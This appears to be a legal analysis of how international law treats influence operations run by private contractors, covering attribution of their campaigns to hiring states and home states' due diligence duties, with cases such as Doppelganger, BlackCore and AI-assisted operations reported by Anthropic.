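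A common definition of disinformation has the same problem. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN's expert on freedom of expression used the term for "false or manipulated information" that causes harm or is meant to. A sincere-sounding opinion from a person who doesn't exist meets this definition only if "manipulated" covers the speaker as well as the content.

### The free-expression objection

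A broader rule could close these gaps, but many free governments have resisted one for decades. They mainly fear that other governments would use it against foreign journalists and domestic critics.

The 1936 International Convention on the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace requires its members to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are incorrect. It covers private stations and doesn't require coercion, so on paper it solves two of the main problems with the non-intervention rule. Lawyers could argue about whether "broadcasting" includes social media. The treaty still has more than thirty members, including Russia, India and Brazil, but Baade found no case in which a state had ever applied it.

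The Soviet Union ratified the convention only in 1982, when it was accusing Western radio stations of subversive propaganda and jamming their signals. Australia, France and Britain responded by withdrawing. In 1981, the UN General Assembly had declared that states must refrain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's affairs. The vote was 102 to 22, with most Western states opposed, so the declaration is poor evidence of a customary rule. In 2019, Russia complained that YouTube was interfering in its sovereign affairs by hosting videos that announced protests.

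In a 2017 joint declaration, the monitors of free expression for the UN and three regional organisations warned that general bans based on "vague and ambiguous ideas", including "false news", are incompatible with international standards, as quoted in Carter-Ruck's *International law and the new dynamics of information conflict*. Several governments have since used laws against false news to prosecute dissidents.

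The most direct reply is in the *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026), by an expert committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. The study calls the choice between free expression and action against foreign manipulation a "false dichotomy" and argues that such operations are not a legitimate exercise of human rights. This is persuasive when everyone agrees that a network is fake. It doesn't help much in a disputed case, because somebody must first decide whether an article belongs to an operation, and the article loses its protection if they decide that it does. The study acknowledges that member states don't share one understanding of foreign manipulation, and it warns that vague criminal laws could damage free expression.

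The committee still concluded that a new legal instrument on foreign manipulation was feasible. It could not say whether this should be a binding convention or a recommendation, and member states disagreed about making such conduct a crime. Europe is considering a text but is still some way from agreeing on a prohibition.

In *Don't Call a Spade a Shovel*, Baade (2020) would reduce the danger by limiting any prohibition to false statements. Baade argues that European human rights law already allows states in principle to restrict false statements, but generally not distorted ones. The test would have to be the same for every country, so that Western governments couldn't condemn in Russian media what they excused in their own. A dishonest government could still label a true report false, but others could at least check the claim.

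The alternative is to prohibit states from concealing their role in influence campaigns. RT, the BBC and a foreign minister could still say whatever they liked under their own names, but a ministry could not post as a thousand invented Corvians. Such a rule would protect foreign media better than a ban on falsehood, and it would cover the contractors' main product. Dissidents often have to write anonymously, but the rule would bind only states, so a critic who used a false name and acted alone would not breach it. A hostile government would have to show that another state was behind the critic before it had a claim.

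Governments that favour the test would also be bound by it. During the Cold War both the United States and the Soviet Union interfered covertly in foreign elections, and Western states still fund media and civic groups abroad. States that do so openly would have little to fear, but any that hide the money would be accepting a rule against their own conduct, which is probably part of why they are reluctant to propose one.

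## When is a contractor's campaign legally the act of a state?

Suppose Corvia can show that sending voters a false polling date breaks international law. Harbour Lane, the marketing firm that sent the notices, can't breach a rule that binds only states, so Corvia has to prove that the notices were legally an act of Belmark, whose foreign ministry hired the firm. That usually depends on what the ministry asked for. Arland, the firm's home state, would be responsible for the notices only in unusual circumstances. If a private company had hired the firm, probably no state would be responsible.

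The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in Articles 4 to 11 of the International Law Commission's 2001 text on state responsibility, which courts and governments largely treat as customary law. They also apply online. In a 2021 statement collected by CCDCOE, Brazil said that cyberspace has no special rule of attribution.

### Government bodies and firms with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own. Organs include ministries, armies and intelligence services at every level of government, so whatever a Chinese provincial government asked of its contractor would be an act of China. Under Article 7, the conduct of officials acting in an official capacity is also the state's, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Belmark therefore can't disclaim the hiring of Harbour Lane by saying that a deputy director did it without the minister's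 permission.

Article 4 may matter more as contractors start to sell software. If a ministry bought a fake-account platform like the one BBS sold, and its own staff launched the accounts, the posts would be the ministry's acts and the company would be only a supplier.

Under a test from the International Court of Justice, a private firm can count as an organ of a state if it is completely dependent on that state and has no real autonomy. Few contractors would meet this test. STOIC, for example, appears to have had several clients, and a firm that can find another customer is not merely the instrument of one government. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2025), in *State Outsourcing of Information Operations*, criticizes the meaning of "complete dependence" as unclear.

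Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but are "empowered by the law of that State" to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". For example, if a private railway has police powers, the state is responsible for the arrests it makes but not for its ticket sales. According to Maddocks, who has written on outsourced government functions, the article is meant to stop states from escaping responsibility by outsourcing.

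Influence contractors seem to fit that purpose but not the wording. Governments rarely pass laws that empower a firm to run fake newspapers, and it is doubtful that running them counts as exercising governmental authority. A firm that ran psychological operations for an army under a specific legal mandate would come closest. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, accepts that a contract can confer the necessary authority. But the contract may be classified, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out, and then a target state can't show its terms. If Article 5 did apply, the hiring state would also be responsible for acts that exceeded the firm's authority, because Article 7 covers such firms as well as officials.

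### Instructions, direction or control

Most contractor cases will depend on Article 8, which attributes private conduct to a state if the people involved were acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Any one of the three is enough. A state gives instructions when it asks a firm to do something on its behalf. Direction implies a continuing relationship in which the state guides the work without ordering each step. Lawyers have argued most about control.

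The court in the *Nicaragua* case refused to treat the contras' abuses of civilians as American acts, despite extensive American support for the contras. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

In 1999, the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. This test requires only that the state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. Paying for and equipping the group is not enough. The state must also help plan and supervise its military operations, though it need not control each one. The tribunal used the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which affected the crimes it could punish, rather than to decide what one state owed another.

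In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility and applied effective control instead. It held that Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide through the Bosnian Serb forces but had failed to prevent it. Effective control remains the majority view, and Chen and colleagues list Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway among the governments that apply it to cyber operations.

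A hired firm is subject to the stricter test, effective control. Even supporters of the overall control test limit it to organised groups, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*. A marketing firm has managers and a payroll, so it is better organised than most groups of hackers, but it is not an armed group. The overall control test would not cover a lone freelancer.

The dispute over control matters less for contractors than for rebels. The contras had their own reasons to fight Nicaragua's government, whereas Harbour Lane has no interest in Corvia's port until Belmark pays it. If the ministry asked for the campaign, Corvia can argue that the firm acted on the state's instructions and doesn't have to prove that officials supervised the work. Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found Evidentiary Dilemmas in Attributing Cyber Operations* gives a similar example, in which a state hires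 a private company for defensive cyber operations and the company's conduct is attributed to the state.

A state's payment to a contractor does not by itself make the contractor's campaign legally an act of the state. A ministry that gives a grant to an existing propaganda website, for example, has not necessarily told it what to publish. Chen and colleagues say that political sympathy, encouragement, the supply of tools and a safe place to work are not enough on their own either.

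Corvia could also base its claim on what the ministry did itself. Signing the contract and paying the firm are acts of Belmark under Article 4, whatever Harbour Lane did next. In *Nicaragua*, American support for the contras was itself an unlawful intervention. By the same reasoning, commissioning a campaign to stop Corvians from voting might itself be an unlawful intervention. This argument doesn't help with a campaign of fake opinions, because paying for something that isn't coercive is unlikely to be coercive either.

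### What the contract has to say

An order for "communications support" is lawful, and according to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that a private firm will carry them out unlawfully. A careful ministry would therefore put as little as possible in writing. But a ministry can be responsible without dictating every post. Chen and colleagues write that instructions need not be particularly detailed, as long as the conduct can be traced back to them. The instructions must still relate to the operation in which the violation occurred.

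The table applies these rules to the three versions of Harbour Lane's campaign. No court has decided such a case, so the answers are estimates. They assume that Corvia's only evidence is the ministry's brief.

| What the ministry asked for | Are the fake citizens Belmark's act? | Is the forged recording? | Is the false polling date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Communications support" in Corvia | Probably not | No | No |
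| A network of invented Corvians who favour the port lease | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A covert campaign to discredit the opposition candidate by any means | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| A covert campaign to keep opposition voters at home by any means | Probably, if the posts discourage voting | Probably, if meant to discourage voting | Probably |

If a firm goes further than its brief, the state's responsibility depends, under the commentary, on whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Suppose the ministry orders a campaign in which fake citizens attack the opposition, and Harbour Lane has one of them make up a bribery allegation. A tribunal could reasonably call that incidental, since smears are a common part of such work. Fake notices from the election commission would be much harder to treat as incidental. But if Belmark had effective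 control of the campaign, it would be responsible even if the firm had ignored particular instructions.

These rules favour a ministry that gives vague orders and asks no questions, though it may find it hard to stay ignorant because contractors tend to report their results. If Harbour Lane described the false notices in its March report and the ministry renewed the contract in April without objecting, Corvia could argue that the renewal was an instruction to send more.

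An AI system may also choose messages that nobody at the firm or the ministry has read, much as Claude chose the personas' reactions in the influence-as-a-service case of 2025. Chen and colleagues warn that automation can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally depends. But a model is not a legal person, so the firm that set it running is still the actor. A ministry that ordered a thousand fake Corvians has no better excuse if software wrote their comments than if a copywriter did.

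The difficult case is a false accusation that neither the firm nor the ministry requested. If they had told the system to attack a candidate, the accusation should probably count as incidental to that instruction, because language models tend to invent facts. Belmark would have a better defence if they had asked only for cheerful posts about jobs. Control over an automated campaign might depend on who could stop it, since officials can't approve thousands of comments a day. Chen and colleagues argue that effective control includes the power to frustrate an operation from start to finish.

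### Adoption and assistance

A state can take responsibility for private conduct afterwards. Under Article 11, it does so if it "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini congratulated them. The International Court of Justice held that this did not make the seizure an act of Iran, but that the continuing occupation became one when Iran's leaders decided to keep the hostages to put pressure on the United States.

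Article 11 will seldom help against an influence campaign, because a state that hires a contractor usually wants to be able to deny involvement. A minister doesn't adopt the campaign by sharing a fake article or benefiting from it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that public support may be enough if the state also helps the wrongdoing to continue. On that view, a home state that praised a firm's campaign and protected its servers from a shutdown might become responsible for what followed.

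Article 16 covers a state that assists another state's wrongful act "with knowledge of the circumstances". The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. If Arland's intelligence service lent Harbour Lane servers, knowing that Belmark wanted to misdirect Corvian voters, Arland would be responsible for its help. But the article applies only when another state has committed a wrongful act, so it doesn't cover help given to a firm with a private client. If Britain did have advance notice of SCL's foreign work, that knowledge alone would not be assistance.

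Except in cases like these, the legal grounds for attribution point to the client's government. If the officials who spoke to the New York Times were right, Israel is responsible for the campaign because it instructed STOIC, not because the firm is based in Tel Aviv.

The routes to attribution also fail when nobody can identify the client. In 1987 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that a claimant must identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". France has strong evidence that BlackCore was the actor in its municipal elections, but BlackCore has no known association with a state. Archimedes' African targets had the same problem in 2019.

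### Who directs the Social Design Agency?

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a public relations company in Moscow. It helps run Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign best known for copying the websites of real newspapers. In September 2024 the US government sought to seize 32 internet domains used in the campaign. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, quotes SDA's internal documents at length.

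SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings connected with Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The FBI agent concluded that "SVK", who led some of these meetings, was Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. At one meeting, SVK told the participants to create a "nuclear psychosis" and to exaggerate. In July 2022 the participants decided to concentrate on Germany. Later that month another participant, whom the agent identified as the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova, instructed them to create websites aimed at Germans.

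The notes also show that officials followed the work. Articles went to SVK's office, and by August 2022 three had been "well received". At a meeting in January 2023, Gambashidze's team was assigned to produce analysis and videos, and the notes record that someone had "reported to the President about the project". According to another note from that month, officials expected fake news from the team every day.

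The Presidential Administration is an organ of Russia, so these notes are strong evidence under Article 8. The order for German websites looks like an instruction, and the regular meetings, tasks and feedback are an even better fit for direction. Effective control is less certain because the notes don't show officials overseeing each article, but a claimant needs to prove only one of instruction, direction or control. Russia is both the home state and the hiring state, but it is responsible for the campaign only as the hiring state.

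The evidence is thinner for the 2024 American election. SDA began developing its "Good Old U.S.A. Project" in autumn 2023, several months after the last meeting notes. The plan proposed spreading false stories among voters in six swing states. Another proposal called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state. These documents show what SDA wanted to do, but a firm may propose more than its client accepts. Some of the work did follow an earlier order. In January 2023 officials had told Gambashidze to plan work through expatriate media, including a link between Israel and the United States, and SDA later proposed a campaign aimed at Israelis and American Jews.

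SDA's history makes it likely that the Kremlin approved the American plans too, but the *Bosnia* judgment requires proof that the state instructed or controlled each operation. At least 27 translation invoices listed files whose names appeared to match headlines on the fake news sites, including one that copied the Washington Post. The invoices link SDA to the articles without showing that any particular official was involved.

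In the affidavit, the agent says SDA worked under the administration's "direction and control". The phrase resembles the wording of Article 8, but the agent was applying American money-laundering and trademark law and had to show only probable cause. Some identifications also depend on initials and first names. Even so, Gambashidze's notes are much better evidence than a contractor's sales brochure, because he wrote them while working with the officials and apparently for internal use. After the United States imposed sanctions on him, he told a relative that what the Americans said about him was "not completely true".

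SDA was still running campaigns in 2026. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent network run by ANO Dialog, the state-linked organisation, had given work to the same contractor. Each subcontractor adds a link that a target state must prove. The notes from 2022 and 2023 would support a claim about Doppelganger's posts before Hungary's 2026 election, but they can't show that anyone in the Kremlin ordered those posts.

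### Who directed the operation linked to the UAE?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned an account used to attack the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and critics of the United Arab Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator used an instruction file to give Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The file described "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and named senior UAE officials as the work's intended recipients.

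The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude also helped draft files on 18 members of the European Parliament and testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions for the speeches ensured that neither mentioned the UAE. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session in its list of trends, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

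Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials "with high confidence" and called it UAE-directed. It did not say publicly whether the operator was an official, a contractor or a volunteer. The difference matters legally because if an official ran the operation in an official capacity, it would be an act of the UAE under Article 4, without proof of instructions.

If the operator was a contractor, Article 8 requires instructions from the state to the operator, but the instructions in the file are from the operator to Claude. The file names a minister as a recipient, which suggests that the minister wanted the work, but contractors also send officials unsolicited proposals. The operator's payments to the social media network do not show who funded the operator itself. The missing evidence would be a message from an official assigning the work, commenting on a draft or approving a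 payment. Anthropic may have such evidence, given its confidence, but it has not published any.

The case for state direction is still considerably stronger than in LKM's operation. It is weaker than the public case against Russia over SDA, because Gambashidze's notes describe meetings where officials spoke and assigned tasks.

### AI logs as evidence

An AI provider's logs might show a contractor pasting in a client's brief, asking for changes after an official's comments, or drafting an invoice. Such logs would provide direct evidence of the client's instructions, which social networks' takedown records seldom do. They could also show whether the firm exceeded its brief, if they included both the brief and the later prompts.

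Chatbot logs are also incomplete evidence of who directs a campaign. In Anthropic's case from the Central African Republic, reused templates suggested that the Russian-speaking operator had done most of the planning before writing any prompts. Operators of an Iranian opposition network repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to approval by a committee. Anthropic thought their tasks were probably assigned centrally but could not verify how much control the leadership had. An operator can also lie to a chatbot about who the client is.

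A provider's records are much stronger evidence when they match something outside the provider's control, such as a bank transfer or an official's calendar. A tribunal would also need to know whether the records were complete. Chen and colleagues say that using AI to analyse evidence raises questions about transparency and verification but does not lower the standard of proof.

American investigators can get at least some company records with a warrant. The Justice Department says they obtained Meta's records on Doppelganger this way and found advertisements apparently made with AI tools and paid for with cards from US financial institutions. A foreign government would usually have to ask the United States for legal assistance or rely on what the company chose to share. The International Court of Justice can ask the states before it for documents, but it cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to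 produce a log.

A target state might hack the contractor's account to get evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the court condemned how Britain had collected evidence in Albanian waters but still used it. Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether states may rely on unlawfully obtained evidence for attribution outside court. The European lawyers think a state may do so if its attribution is correct, although it remains responsible for the unlawful collection. The Chinese lawyers think a state should not base a public accusation or a response on such evidence.

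### Should the tests be looser?

Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks Article 8 lets states avoid responsibility by outsourcing. In one scenario, a government hires a contractor to undermine a vaccination campaign abroad, then an official review finds that the government did not exercise enough control over the contractor. Mackenzie-Gray Scott says the scenario is real and points to General Dynamics Information Technology, an American contractor.

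The proposed solution is to revive the test in the Commission's 1974 draft of whether a person was "in fact acting on behalf of" the state. Instructions, direction and control would still be evidence of this, but a tribunal could also consider other links. For a contractor, these might include the purpose of the payments, the reports it sent and whether it would have run the campaign without the client. This would make it harder for Belmark to avoid responsibility by using a vague contract.

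The scenario is perhaps a weaker objection to Article 8 than Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests, because a government that hires a firm to spread anti-vaccine messages has given an instruction, even if it then supervises the firm badly. The looser test would help most when the brief is ambiguous or the contract is secret. But it would make the law less predictable, and a government that openly funded a foreign newspaper could face a claim that the newspaper acted on its behalf. States would also have to accept the change, and many of them now cite Article 8 as existing law.

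Others would adopt the overall control test for cyber operations, where states often work through deniable intermediaries. Chen and colleagues say this could become a special customary rule if enough states accepted it, but that it is too early to say they have. They also doubt that it would solve the problem, since many online groups are loosely organised and follow shared aims more than orders. That objection is weaker for a firm with an ordinary management structure, but a claimant would still have to prove the client's funding and general supervision.

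A more radical proposal would shift the burden of proof to the state whose infrastructure was used for a wrongful operation, because that state can get at local servers and witnesses more easily than the victim can. Chen and colleagues deny that current law does this. A UN group of government experts also warned in 2015 that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

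Reversing the burden of proof would often place it on the wrong government in cases involving influence contractors. Arland could search Harbour Lane's office and still not know what Belmark's ministry had told the firm. Operators could also use the rule to frame another country. Israel, for example, might have had to disprove its involvement in the International Burke Institute, which only claimed to be Israeli.

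## Must a state stop influence contractors based on its territory?

Arland's government may never learn what Belmark's ministry told Harbour Lane, but it can send the police to the firm's office. If Arland knows about the campaign and does nothing, Corvia may have a claim against it. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from harming other states. Courts have applied this duty to minefields and factory fumes. Whether it also covers fake newspapers is less certain, because governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online and many influence campaigns may not violate any right of the target state.

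### Where the duty comes from

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn the ships, because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines. The court said a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". In the same way, Arland would be responsible for what its officials failed to do about Harbour Lane, not for Harbour Lane's posts.

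An older case more closely resembles the contractor trade. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the warship Alabama for the Confederacy, which used it to attack the Union's merchant ships. The American minister in London had warned the British government, but officials acted too late to stop the ship from sailing. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and ordered it to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the Alabama and other ships. They rejected Britain's defense that its own law had given officials too little power to act. The precedent is limited because the two countries had agreed on the rules in a treaty beforehand, and those rules concerned a neutral country's duties in wartime. *Back to the Roots* draws on the law of neutrality to consider the future of due diligence in cyberspace.

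A second line of cases concerns harm that crosses a border, whether or not anyone has violated a right. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a private smelter in Canada damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state must protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals" within its jurisdiction, at least if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Lawyers call this the no-harm principle.

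The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that a state can breach its obligations by failing to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private emissions. Because the breach is the state's own failure to regulate, nobody has to show that the emissions are acts of the state. This reasoning carries over well to influence contractors because it follows from the ordinary law of state responsibility. The demanding standard that the court set for governments is harder to carry over, because the court based it on environmental law, climate treaties and a large body of agreed science. No comparable science exists on how fake newspapers affect elections.

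Due diligence concerns a state's conduct, not results. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes it as a duty of best efforts. If Arland's police search Harbour Lane's office and the firm still publishes from a server abroad, Arland has probably done enough. But Arland can also ignore a firm for years without breaching the *Corfu Channel* rule, as long as the firm never carries out the harmful act.

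### What a home state has to know and do

The duty applies only if Arland knew or should have known about the harmful act. In *Corfu Channel*, the court refused to assume that a government knows about everything that happens on its territory, and relied instead on evidence of how closely Albania watched the coast. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state needs institutions capable of learning about harmful operations, but doesn't have to go looking for them.

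The government would therefore learn very little from a complaint by Corvia's embassy about "bots from Arland". A takedown record that named Harbour Lane and described its methods would be much more informative, and officials who ignored it could hardly claim they did not know about the firm when its next campaign began.

The duty is less clear when a government knows that firms on its territory sell influence operations but doesn't know about a particular campaign. The *Tallinn Manual* limits the duty to operations that are under way or about to start. On that view, Arland need not act against a contractor between campaigns. Coco and de Souza Dias think the duty begins once a state knows of a serious risk, even if the operation is still some way off. Their view fits this trade better, because investigators often trace a campaign only after it has ended.

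The next condition is capacity. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice measured Serbia's duty to prevent genocide by its ability to influence the people likely to commit it. That ability depended partly on Serbia's distance from the events and on its political and other links with the Bosnian Serb leaders. Serbia couldn't defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway.

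A home state can influence a marketing firm by more ordinary means, such as inspecting its accounts, questioning its managers and seizing its computers. The capacity test is therefore easy to apply here, and most home states would meet it. A state where the firm is only registered, with its staff working elsewhere, could do less.

Other parts of the *Bosnia* judgment don't apply directly to influence contractors. Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the court warned that it wasn't setting a general rule for every duty to prevent harm. The judgment also suggests that a target state may struggle to win compensation. The court ordered none because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre at Srebrenica. Corvia would have similar trouble proving that a police visit to Harbour Lane would have changed the vote on the port lease.

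Finally, the state must take reasonable measures. Coco and de Souza Dias divide this into two obligations. A state must have a basic legal and administrative system for dealing with such harm, and trying to build one isn't enough. It must then use that system as well as it reasonably can. They say reporting an incident and sharing information about it will often be enough.

For Arland, reasonable measures might mean asking Harbour Lane who its client is, making sure the firm keeps its records, and passing what it learns to Corvia. Licensing contractors would be more ambitious. Arland would also have to respect free expression, so it couldn't shut down a website simply because a foreign government had called it fake.

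The *Alabama* award suggests that Arland can't excuse itself by saying it has no law against running fake newspapers. But nobody has settled how much legislation it needs. Coco and de Souza Dias refer to legislation on cybercrime and the misuse of information technology, which may not cover a contractor that runs a fake newspaper for foreign readers without hacking anything.

### Does the duty bind states online?

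In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary, non-binding norm that a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory to commit "internationally wrongful acts" with information technology. In 2021 its successor explained that a state should acknowledge any complaint it receives and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has occurred. Acknowledging a complaint doesn't mean accepting what it alleges, and the experts didn't expect governments to monitor all activity on their networks.

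Many governments go further and treat the duty as law. The Netherlands considers due diligence an obligation in its own right, though it applies only if the consequences for the victim state are sufficiently serious. Coco and de Souza Dias list France, Estonia, Finland, Japan, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Austria and several Latin American countries among the states whose statements support a duty. Germany took a similar position in 2021, as did the African Union in 2024.

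On the other side, Coco and de Souza Dias count Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and Britain as states that rejected or questioned a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace between 2020 and 2021. Britain argued that governments would not keep calling due diligence a voluntary norm if it were already a binding rule there. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, saw states cooperating voluntarily but no legal duty to do so. Some governments may also fear the cost of compliance, or that a binding duty would give other states more occasions to retaliate. Israel and Britain have both been home to well-known influence contractors, so they have something to lose from a strict rule, although nothing suggests that they had contractors in mind when they took these positions.

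Scholars are divided too. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* treats due diligence as a binding obligation that varies with a state's capacity. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that diligence duties belong to specific rules and that lawyers can't derive new ones from a free-standing principle. Kenny also finds too little state practice to support a customary rule for cyberspace, and treats attempts to establish one as proposals for new law.

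Like Kenny, Coco and de Souza Dias don't rely on a special cyber rule. They argue that the old duties already apply, since a computer is a tool and international law covers its use unless states have agreed otherwise. Kenny's objection is strongest against a duty on states that hackers merely route their traffic through, because such a state would have to monitor its networks to notice anything.

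An influence contractor is easier to deal with. Harbour Lane has staff, an office and a bank account in Arland, so the government can reach it without monitoring the internet. It would be strange if Arland had to act when people in that office built a bomb for use in Corvia, but not when they used a laptop to do damage there. I think the more serious doubt about contractors is whether their campaigns are the kind of harm that the duty covers.

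### Whose rights does the campaign violate?

The *Corfu Channel* rule protects the rights of other states, so its scope depends on the rules about what states may do to each other. If those rules allow Belmark to flood Corvia with fake citizens, doing so violates none of Corvia's rights, and Arland has nothing to prevent. Uncertainty about coercion and sovereignty therefore makes the scope of Arland's duty uncertain too. Lahmann (2022), in *Remarks by Henning Lahmann*, observed that after several years of debate, fundamental concerns remained about how scholars and governments treat even state-led influence operations.

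A private client complicates the question. Suppose a shipping company, rather than Belmark's ministry, pays Harbour Lane to send Corvian voters a false polling date. The prohibition of intervention binds only states, so it does not bind Harbour Lane or the shipping company.

One answer is that Arland then has no duty to act. The UN norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which must be attributable to a state. Governments also seem to have been cautious when they specified which private activities a state must not tolerate. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations forbids states to tolerate subversive, terrorist or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government, so it does not cover a marketing firm that misleads voters.

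The opposite answer starts from the wording of *Corfu Channel*, which refers to acts contrary to other states' rights and doesn't require a wrongful act by a state. The court held Albania responsible without finding out who had laid the mines. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts accepted a version of this view, extending the duty to private conduct that would have been unlawful if the home state had carried it out. Under this test, Arland would have to stop Harbour Lane from sending Corvians a false polling date, whoever was paying, because Arland couldn't lawfully send one itself. Coco and de Souza Dias don't accept the manual's test as an exact statement of the rule, but they agree that the duty doesn't depend on attribution. They think a state might breach it by failing to stop an operation that interferes with another state's ability to hold elections.

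The broader answer is more convincing. A private armed band that crosses a border can't breach the rules on the use of force between states either, yet nobody concludes that its home state may ignore it. The broader answer is also more practical because contractors hide their clients. Under the narrower answer, Arland wouldn't know whether it had a duty to act until it had finished the investigation that the duty requires.

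Even the broader answer doesn't help Corvia against a campaign that Arland could lawfully run itself. Corvia would have to rely instead on the no-harm principle, which covers significant harm from lawful activities. Coco and de Souza Dias apply it to reputational injuries and political consequences as well as physical damage. The International Law Commission defines "significant" harm as harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious.

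This would probably cover too much. An accurate foreign news report that forces a minister to resign has political consequences across a border, and no government should have to prevent it. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are also narrower, because they apply only to activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences". States could decide to extend the principle to deception, but the smelter and climate cases don't show that they already have.

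The table shows when Arland would have to act under each approach, assuming that it knows about the campaign.

| Campaign in Corvia | Only a state's wrongful act counts | Private acts count if Arland couldn't lawfully do the same | Significant harm is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| False polling date, paid for by Belmark | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it misleads many voters |
| False polling date, paid for by a shipping company | No | Yes | Yes, if it misleads many voters |
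| Forged recording, paid for by Belmark | Only if a lie can break the rules between states | Only if a lie can break the rules between states | Probably, if it spreads widely |
| Forged recording, paid for by a shipping company | No | Only if a lie can break the rules between states | Probably, if it spreads widely |
| Fake citizens with ordinary opinions, either client | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, but the harm is hard to prove |

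### Israel after France's request

The smears against the three French candidates resemble the forged recording more than the false polling date, so France would first have to establish that lies can violate a state's rights. The campaign's small audience wouldn't help France's case. VIGINUM treated the campaign as a threat to France's fundamental interests, but that is a test in French law, and Israel doesn't have to accept the result as a finding about international law.

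France would also struggle to show that Israel knew about the campaign in time to stop it before the elections ended on 22 March. In May, Israel's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of BlackCore but didn't address whether France had been in touch, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Israel had learned from the earlier cases of Archimedes and STOIC that firms in Tel Aviv sold such campaigns, but those cases gave it no notice of an unregistered outfit with a new name.

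By 11 June Israel had no such excuse, because VIGINUM had presented its findings and France had asked for what Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu called "assistance and explanations" (TRT World, *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections*). In his reported remarks, Lecornu did not accuse Israel of breaching a legal duty. Israel could no longer stop the French campaign, but it could still investigate who had run it or prevent another one.

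Israel has the capacity to investigate. Its police could question the two Tel Aviv companies that reporters linked to BlackCore's servers, though both deny any connection. The police could also look for contracts and payments that French investigators can't reach on their own.

Israel was reasonable to wait a few weeks for details from the French inquiry, since an investigator would want the evidence behind VIGINUM's published findings. Waiting becomes less reasonable with time, because Israel could have started with the findings themselves. Neither government has since given a prominent public account of progress, though they may be cooperating privately. If France has handed over its evidence and Israel has done nothing with it, France has a good case that Israel has not exercised due diligence. Israel could still answer that it has never accepted a binding duty of this kind online.

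### France as the home state of LKM

Lecornu also said he had no doubt that Israel would have gone to the French ambassador if a private French group had interfered in Israel from French soil. Three months later, Anthropic exposed LKM, the French advertising agency behind a network of fake news sites. The sites concentrated on the United States, Brazil, the Democratic Republic of Congo and France, so France was both LKM's home state and one of the targets.

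France would find it harder than Israel to deny that the duty exists, because it has told the UN that due diligence applies online. It would have a better defence on the facts, since LKM's sites had few real readers and no known link to a government. Siding with Congo in its dispute with Rwanda, as the sites did, doesn't violate Rwanda's rights, though Rwanda might object. A foreign government would have to identify particular false stories that interfered with a decision reserved to its own state, and show that France had known about them.

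Since September, France has had a name and a good starting point for an investigation. According to Anthropic, the operators registered the sites' domains from France within a ten-week period in mid-2025 and ran all the sites on shared infrastructure. Anthropic generally shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate, but it doesn't mention the French authorities in its account of the LKM case.

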